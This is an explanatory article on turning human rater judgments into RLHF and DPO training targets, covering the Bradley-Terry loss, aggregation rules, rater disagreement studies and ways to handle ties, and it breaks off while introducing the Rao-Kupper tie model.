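# How human judgments are processed into training targets for language models

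## From a rater's answer to a reward: the steps in between

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and adjust the model to produce more of what raters preferred. Training requires numbers, but a rater's answer is something like "the second one is slightly better". Before training starts, developers have to convert these answers into numbers and decide what to do when raters disagree.

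Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer without a rater, but no program can check whether a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives that example to explain why Nvidia still collected human judgments. Nvidia gathered more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, with three to five raters on each comparison.

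Their raters chose one of six grades, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, or marked that neither response was valid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five grades, with "about the same" in the middle. A rater who sees no difference has to favour one response on the six-grade form but can record a tie on the five-grade one, so the form slightly affects the raw data.

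### The 2017 starting point

The modern version of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games, not text. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. With 900 of these answers, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious formula.

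The form had four answers: the first clip, the second clip, equally good, or unable to compare. Christiano and colleagues stored each usable comparison as a pair of probabilities. The preferred clip got 1 and the other got 0. Equally good clips got one half each, which trained the system to give them similar scores. If the person could not compare the clips, the researchers left the comparison out of the database, so it had no effect on training. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

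All three decisions take a sentence or two in the paper, and developers of language models still face versions of each.

### Fitting and using a reward model

The usual procedure for language models has three stages. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next they fit a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt. The reward model is commonly itself a language model, with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring responses. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw.

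Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists some of what goes into that one score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two responses and $d = r(B) - r(A)$ for the reward gap. The model holds that a rater prefers B with probability

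$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A gap of zero between two scores means the rater is equally likely to choose either option, and a larger gap means a more predictable choice. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores whose predictions match the targets. Let $q$ be the target, the probability that training assigns to B being preferred. The loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for one comparison is

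$$L(d) = -q\,\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

Christiano and colleagues wrote the loss in this general form. Many later papers give only the special case $q = 1$, where the second term vanishes and leaves $-\ln\sigma(d)$. Readers who see only that form can easily miss that $q = 1$ is a choice of target.

To find the gap that minimises the loss, differentiate. The derivative of $\ln\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, and that of $\ln(1-\sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$, so

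$$L'(d) = -q\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr) + (1-q)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - q.$$

This is zero exactly when $\sigma(d) = q$. The second derivative, $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, is always positive, so there is only one minimum, and solving for $d$ puts it at

$$d^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A target of 0.5 gives a gap of 0, a target of 0.75 gives $\ln 3$ (1.10), and a target of 0.9 gives $\ln 9$ (2.20). At $q = 1$ the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap grows, so only something outside the comparison can limit the gap. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores for this reason. Developers usually pass over the data only once, which also limits how far the scores can spread.

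*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough idea of how certain a single answer is. Ten of its participants judged the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. A crude estimate assumes that all pairs were equally hard, that the two sessions were independent and that nobody recorded a tie. Under these assumptions, a rater who picks the favoured response with probability $p$ repeats the choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 at $p = 0.8$. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, but training with a target of 1 would push the gap past that value without limit.

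The assumption of 10% random answers leaves the targets alone and changes the prediction from $\sigma(d)$ to $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. One contrary answer can then add at most $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.00, to the loss, which limits the effect of a careless click. The assumption also raises the best gap, from 1.10 to 1.25 if 75% of answers favour B and from 2.20 to 2.83 if 90% do, because random answers now account for part of the dissent.

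### Does the size of the gap matter?

No reward model reaches the ideal gap on every comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot contest that compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a training dataset typically appears in only one. Its score therefore depends mostly on how much it resembles other responses, and $d^*$ is best read as the gap that one comparison pushes the network towards while thousands of others push it in other directions.

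Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any rescaling that keeps the order would work equally well. If they are right in general, it hardly matters whether the target is 0.75 or 0.9, since both put B ahead.

When a developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the top score, only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the size of the gaps matters too. The best attainable model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two responses' scores differ by $d$, that model multiplies their starting relative odds by $e^{d/\beta}$, so doubling the gap from 1.10 to 2.20 squares that factor. How certain a developer makes the targets therefore affects the finished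 model.

### Skipping the reward model

That same formula is the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler route. If every reward function implies a best language model, one can run the formula backwards and read a reward off the language model. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy from which it started. The reward of a response is then $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is awkward to compute but depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels and the reward gap becomes

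$$d = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right].$$

Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss with $q = 1$ and trained the language model on it directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their derivation does not depend on that value of $q$, and the general loss works the same way.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a target of 0.75, or a three-to-one preference for B, corresponds to multiplying the odds of B over A by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. This large factor amounts to a small change per word, because the probability of a response is a product over all its words. Spread over 200 words, the factor comes to less than 6% a word.

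The choice between a reward model and DPO changes little for the person preparing the data. Both methods use the same comparisons and the same loss, and both need someone to set the targets beforehand.

### Three numbers for each comparison

Nearly every choice between the raw answers and the loss sets one of three numbers. One is the target $q$. Another is the weight $w$, which is how much the comparison counts. The last is the margin $m$, an extra gap that the scores must reach before the loss treats the comparison as learned. With all three in place the loss is

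$$L(d) = w\Bigl[-q\,\ln\sigma(d-m) - (1-q)\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d-m)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

its slope is $w\,(\sigma(d-m) - q)$, and its minimum lies at $d = m + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. (This is for a comparison in which B is the favoured response. Where raters favour A, the margin changes sign.)

The margin moves the minimum by its own size, so a target of 0.75 with a margin of 1 gives a gap of 2.10 instead of 1.10. The weight does not move the minimum of a single comparison, but it matters when comparisons conflict, because a comparison with weight 3 has the same effect as three copies with weight 1. A weight of 0 removes the comparison.

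Developers can use the same information about a judgment or a rater in different ways. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried grades of preference strength from 1 to 3 as a margin in one loss and as a weight in another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes two uses for a measure of each rater's consistency. Developers can drop raters who fall below a threshold, which gives them a weight of 0, or keep the inconsistent raters and give their judgments less weight.

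A few choices do not fit the scheme. The assumption of random answers changes the prediction formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of scores. Decisions about which raters to hire and how to instruct them come before all of this and affect every number that follows.

Someone preparing a dataset meets the remaining decisions roughly in this order:

1. What does "no difference" become? It can be a target of one half, half a vote for each side, or a reason to drop the comparison. (Some researchers instead use a model with a separate probability for ties.)
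2. Several raters have judged the same pair, and an aggregation rule has to turn their answers into one target.
3. Some comparisons look too contested or too careless to keep, and a filter sets their weight to 0.
4. The remaining targets may be too certain. Label smoothing by 0.1, for instance, turns a target of 1 into 0.9 and so replaces an unlimited gap with one of 2.20.
5. Where raters recorded how strongly they felt, that strength can raise the weight or the margin, or developers can throw it away. Lambert describes throwing it away as the most common practice.

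### Five raters, one comparison

Suppose five raters score response B against response A on a scale from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), with 0 for a tie. Three mildly prefer B (+1 each), one sees no difference (0), and one strongly prefers A (−3), so the average score is 0.

| Rule | Target for B | Weight | Reward gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | no finite value |
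| Majority vote, then label smoothing by 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Share of votes, leaving out the tie | 0.75 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Share of votes, with the tie as half a vote each | 0.70 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average score, read as a tie | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score, with ties discarded | none | 0 | no effect |

These rules are all ordinary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which here gives 3.5 votes out of 5.

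Entering the five answers as five separate comparisons doesn't avoid the problem, because it still combines the raters. The loss is linear in the target $q$, so the five losses add up to five times the loss at their average target. With the tie entered as one half, the five comparisons are equivalent to a single comparison with a target of 0.70 and a weight of 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general result of this kind.

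The order of the steps also matters. Averaging the five scores first gives 0, because the −3 cancels the three +1s, and a developer who then discards ties loses the comparison. In both HelpSteer datasets, Wang and colleagues instead keep the three scores that lie closest together and average only those. Their raters could not enter a 0, but the rule can still be applied here. It keeps the three +1s and drops the 0 and the −3, so the result is a unanimous slight preference for B, with no trace of the strong objection.

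### When a choice is a value judgment

For some choices, one row of the table is correct, and a developer can find out which with enough measurement. Other choices are value judgments, where the data cannot settle the choice and the defensible options favour different people or different kinds of answer.

An invented case from Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates the second condition. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most come from high-income families and prefer responses about topics other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training follows the majority's preference, so the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the grant are much worse off.

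Suppose the five raters are five of those students, and A mentions the grant while B leaves it out. A majority vote trains the chatbot to leave it out. Counting strength of feeling gives each side three points, so the chatbot learns no preference. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of the split, but it would not show whether one strong need should count as much as three mild preferences.

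The standard check doesn't help much either. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with comparisons they held back from training. But the labels on those comparisons also combine several people's answers, so a reward model trained on majority votes will tend to look good when tested against majority votes.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces the disagreement over targets to the question of what raters are for. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. Dissent is then noise, and an all-or-nothing target is usually appropriate. The same target is defensible if raters give evidence about a fact, because a majority of fairly reliable judges tends to be right. If they instead give evidence about what a community thinks, the split is the finding, so Coyne recommends a proportional target. Finally,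 raters might hold some authority as a representative sample of the public, in which case the choice of target needs a further argument about fairness. The dataset has no column showing which of these roles the raters had. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise cites work in social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, that treats combining preferences as a normative choice.

By contrast, OpenAI made a technical decision when training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, all closely related. When OpenAI shuffled these comparisons into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted. According to Lambert, OpenAI then divided the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons from its prompt. This changes the loss quite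 a lot, but it meets neither condition. Developers can use fresh prompts to test whether the reward model predicts better with the correction, and the correction puts no group of raters at a disadvantage. (That would change if the developers had deliberately collected more responses on some subjects than on others.) Shifting all the scores so that they average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, is even more clearly technical, because it doesn't change the difference between any two scores.

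Whether removing a score corrects an error depends on what the rater meant. If the rater who entered −3 misread the scale and meant +3, removing the score does correct an error, and asking the rater again would confirm it. But if the rater meant −3, removing it favors the other four raters' judgments over a genuine disagreement.

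## Finding out why raters disagree before changing the data

A developer can ask a rater whether a single −3 was a slip, but asking about each of ten thousand comparisons would take too long. The developer therefore has to infer the cause of most disagreement from patterns in the answers and from follow-up questions on a sample.

Most disagreements between raters have one of four causes. A rater may have made an error, such as misreading the scale or missing a false statement. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that raters judge the responses against different interpretations of it. Raters may also differ in taste, such as how long they think a response should be, or how it should be laid out, or in values, such as whether they think a chatbot should answer a dangerous question. Only an error justifies correcting a rater's answer. An ambiguous prompt should be rewritten, or the chatbot should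 ask what the user meant.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement makes a dataset look more reliable than it is when nearly everyone picks B, because two people who click B without reading also agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that would remain if their answers were shuffled.

The quadratic-weighted version also counts distance, so a rater who calls B much better is further from one who calls it much worse than from one who calls it slightly better. If two raters give grades $x_i$ and $y_i$ to comparison $i$ out of $n$, then

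$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (x_i-y_j)^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the two raters' grades on the same comparison. The denominator is the average squared difference over every pairing of one rater's grades with the other's, which is the average that shuffling the grades would give. Full agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

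Here are three invented raters grading six comparisons from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Kappa with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | |
| Rater Y | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0.58 |
| Rater Z | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | 0.17 |

The squared differences between X and Y are 1, 1, 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average 1.67. The 36 possible pairings average 4, so kappa is 1 − 1.67/4, or 0.58. Z matches X exactly on two comparisons and picks the opposite response on two, just as Y does. But Z's reversals span three grades instead of two, which doubles the average squared difference and cuts kappa to 0.17. (Unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, is 0.08 for both.)

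When two raters use the scale the same way, this kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their grades. It therefore drops when the responses are close in quality, even if the raters are careful.

### Ten causes of disagreement in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed diagnosis so far of why raters disagree. It uses the individual answers behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons, four raters per comparison chose a response or a tie and marked their choice as slightly or significantly better. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 comparisons, three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two responses as a slight preference, and a difference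 of two or more as a significant one.

"Diverging Preferences" calls a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. Two slight preferences for A against two for B don't count. 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two forms asked different questions, and MultiPref's fourth rater added another chance of dissent, so these figures don't show that its raters were worse.

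These figures also don't show how much of the disagreement comes from different preferences. Suppose all raters share the same preferences but each picks the wrong response 20% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. With two possible answers, each correct half the time, two raters would agree on 68% of comparisons and kappa would be 0.36, which lies between the two measured values. The real forms had more grades, so the comparison is only approximate, but kappas this low can occur even when all raters share the same preferences.

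To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. The percentages for these categories add up to more than 100 because one comparison can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
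| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
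| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Help with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two answers to a number theory question, recommending different algorithms | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement, and that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of it. The figures for safety and refusals probably reflect the prompts more than the raters, since MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection on harmful requests.

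The "errors" row covers faults in the responses, which some raters missed or minded less than others. No row covers raters who clicked at random. If someone did that on the necklace question, where one response is nearly seven times as long as the other, a researcher reading it later would reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The table is good evidence that most contested comparisons contain something sensible to disagree about, but weaker evidence that the raters disagreed for those reasons.

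Reading comparisons to find out why raters disagreed also requires judgment. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new comparisons from each dataset, their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58.

### Reward models do not notice where people split

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models are less certain when people disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority's choice or on every rater's answer as a separate comparison. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, on comparisons held back from training, where 0.5 means it scored both equally.

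| Type of comparison | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all answers | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejects the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

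On MultiPref, the majority-trained model was slightly more certain about comparisons where raters diverged than about those where they agreed. It could hardly have learned to tell the two apart from its training data, because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one produce the same label.

Training on every answer makes a three-to-one vote act as a target of 0.75. This lowered the model's certainty, but by about as much on comparisons where raters agreed as on those where they diverged. A probability of 0.663 is reasonable for a comparison that splits people three to one, but comparisons on which nobody dissented got 0.669, so the model had learned that people often disagree but not which comparisons they disagree on.

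A different kind of reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5, did little better. When trained on combined labels, its predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 0.81 points where raters agreed, 0.71 on diverging comparisons and 0.83 where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

Asking an AI model to judge the responses doesn't replace finding out why raters disagree either. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref comparisons and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often in diverging comparisons (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%).

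In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used more raters, collecting 25 judgments on each of 500 comparisons, all for open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Scores from language models, reward models and AI judges correlated less strongly with the average human rating where the raters disagreed most. Some of that drop may be statistical, because contested responses tend to have similar average ratings, and correlations weaken when ratings vary little.

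### Predicting disagreement with a second number

A single score cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to produce two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. A rater's reward for the response is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the difference between two responses follows

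$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\bigr).$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for a rater's tendency to judge similar responses alike. It rises with the share of raters who called the comparison a tie, and the model uses it only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the share of raters who gave it.

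If two responses, A and B, have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split equally between A and B. An ordinary reward model would give a reward gap of zero in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues flag disagreement as likely when the difference between the means is small and the standard deviations are large. They measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen comparison on which raters disagreed gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen one on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

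The natural way to predict disagreement with an ordinary reward model is to look for a small reward gap between responses. For the majority-trained models, this did slightly worse than guessing, scoring 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance model reached 0.615 on MultiPref, the 0.16 gain the paper reports, but gained only about 0.10 on HelpSteer2. A different design, which predicts how raters will spread their scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, a gain of 0.16. An earlier mean-and-variance model from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and strength of preference, scored 0.549 and 0.573 on the two datasets respectively and was much worse at predicting which response people preferred.

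A predictor with an AUROC of 0.65 still ranks the wrong comparison first about one time in three. That is too inaccurate to decide what to do with a single comparison, but it can help choose which comparisons people should review. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a test set drawn from real conversations, and read the 50 that looked most divisive. Of these, 21 raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were ambiguous.

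### When several responses are acceptable

The discussion so far has treated disagreement as a split over which response is better. But raters who pick different winners may both think either response is acceptable, and a form that makes them choose won't record this.

*Hidden Consensus* tested the idea with 20 Malaysian raters and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses. Three raters marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short written reason. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the other accepted ones.

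One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Someone from Sabah might reasonably give the later date.

The 79% mainly reflects how often these raters accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgment had been an independent coin toss with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. A stricter count, of prompts on which all three raters accepted at least two responses, is also close to the coin-toss figure, at 21.5% against about 18%.

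The raters' written reasons are better evidence of whether a disagreement comes from carelessness. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and the norms of private business, and wrote that they did so because it explained this tension. A careless rater would be unlikely to write that reason.

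Whether this counts against ordinary preference training depends on the target. A modest reward gap can express that two responses are both acceptable and one is better, but a target of 1 can't express this because it sets no limit on the gap.

### When an answer is not a stable preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered because someone had asked.

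Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into genuine preferences and three other types. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a rater who did not read the response.

One test used PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases where a rater scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive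 the other.

These proportions describe only answers that had already proved inconsistent, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The method is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had used the lack of any plausible basis for a preference as a criterion for that label.

The other test used PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

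The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, dropping inconsistent raters may also produce a stricter model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

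Both tests used ratings on a 100-point scale. A rater whose score drifts from 87 to 54 might still pick the same response in a direct comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between responses that clearly differ in quality are probably more stable.

*Hidden Consensus* and Ghafouri and colleagues give developers conflicting advice about the same data. If a rater accepts all three responses to a question about religion, *Hidden Consensus* treats the judgments as support for three legitimate points of view and argues for preserving them. Ghafouri and colleagues would first ask whether the rater would accept the same three next week. They also recommend keeping differences between people whose answers pass such tests, so the disagreement is about what to assume before testing. *Hidden Consensus* collected each judgment only once, so it cannot show that the judgments would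 last. Ghafouri and colleagues had repeated ratings but guessed at the reasons from the content. A developer can collect both repeated ratings and raters' reasons.

### Checks to run on a sample

**Ask the same rater again.** A rater who picks B on a given comparison with probability $p$ again repeats the choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Answers from two raters with probabilities $p$ and $p'$ match with probability $pp'+(1-p)(1-p')$. Averaged over raters,

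$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where the variance measures how much raters' probabilities differ on the same comparison. If raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time and match each other 80% of the time too, the variance is zero and nothing suggests a lasting difference between them. If they match each other only 65% of the time, the variance is 0.075, which means that raters' probabilities typically lie about 27 points from the average. That is a real difference, on top of a fair amount of inconsistency.

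If raters make the same choice 80% of the time when they see a comparison again, about 200 repeated comparisons, spread over many raters, are enough to estimate that rate to within roughly 6 points. The second round should come days later, because raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Swapping the order of the responses in some repeats shows whether position affects the choice.

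Repeat ratings cannot catch a rater who misunderstands the task in the same way every time, but a written explanation usually can. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will be consistent, so their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences. If their explanations show that they interpret the word differently, the remedy is clearer instructions. Written reasons also help separate taste ("too long") from factual claims that someone can check. Some raters will make up a reason after choosing, so it is worth asking again in the repeat round to see whether the reason changes.

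Measuring repeat agreement separately for each type of prompt can reveal differences that one overall kappa would hide. For example, low repeat agreement on greetings would call for quite different treatment from high repeat agreement on refusals. Kappa can also mislead when comparing types of prompt, because a type that tends to produce similar responses will have a low kappa whoever the raters are. Reporting the average squared difference between ratings alongside kappa helps.

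Developers can check whether raters agree more within groups than across them. If they do, the groups differ in a way that random error would not produce, such as in their values or in how they read the instructions. Researchers have found such differences between demographic groups. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, judging by PluriHarms, where demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or nothing about which raters were inconsistent. With only a handful of raters in a group, one unusual person can produce the whole effect, so the developer should repeat the calculation leaving out one rater at a time.

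## Deciding what a tie means

The Bradley-Terry model splits all the probability between A winning and B winning, so it has no outcome for a tie, where the rater sees no difference. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) found ties in 29.4% of the votes in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. Handling ties badly can therefore spoil a lot of training data.

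### What a rater may mean by a tie

One of those arena users asked for the height of Mount Everest. Both chatbots gave 8,848 metres, and one added a paragraph about the Himalayas and Sir George Everest. The user saw no obvious difference between the responses, probably because the question was too easy to reveal one. Another rater might record a tie because two essays are excellent in different ways, because both answers are wrong, or because the rater can't follow the code in the responses.

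These ties call for different treatment. A target of one half suits the two excellent essays and the Everest question, where it also trains the reward model not to score a response higher for the extra paragraph. A rater who can't follow the code has given no evidence that the responses are equal, so that comparison should get a weight of 0. A target of one half may correctly describe how two wrong responses compare, but the loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so training treats two terrible responses exactly like two excellent ones. A developer who wants to use the fact that both are bad has to record it separately.

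Few annotation forms distinguish all four meanings of a tie. Christiano and colleagues separated "equally good" from "unable to compare" in 2017. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one button for equally good responses and another for "both bad / cannot judge", which combines two different answers.

*SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, uses ties between two good videos but not between two bad ones. It argues that treating two bad videos as equal would make the reward model worse at telling videos apart. Ties between good videos keep their scores close together. Without them, the reward model can score a few videos much higher than they deserve, and a generator trained on those scores will drift towards making similar videos.

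### Discarding ties or splitting them

Suppose ten raters judge one comparison. Six prefer B, one prefers A and three record a tie.

Discarding the ties leaves six votes to one, which gives a target of 6/7 and a reward gap of $\ln 6$, or 1.79. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 7.5 to 2.5, a target of 0.75 and a gap of 1.10. Discarding ties measures how people split when they notice a difference, while counting them as half-wins also treats the three people who noticed none as evidence that the difference is small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied both rules to arena votes and likewise found that discarding ties made the differences between chatbots look larger.

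A developer could also toss a coin to decide each tie. On average this is the same as half-wins, but this comparison could come out anywhere from 9–1, with a gap of 2.20, to 6–4, with a gap of 0.41. Coin tosses only add noise, so they are only worth using if the training software can't accept a target of one half.

### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians worked out two ways to give ties their own probability long before language models existed. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. With $d$ as the reward gap in favour of B, their model is

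$$P(B \succ A)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(A \succ B)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Many papers write the formula with $e^{\alpha}$ as the parameter and call it $\theta$ or $\nu$.

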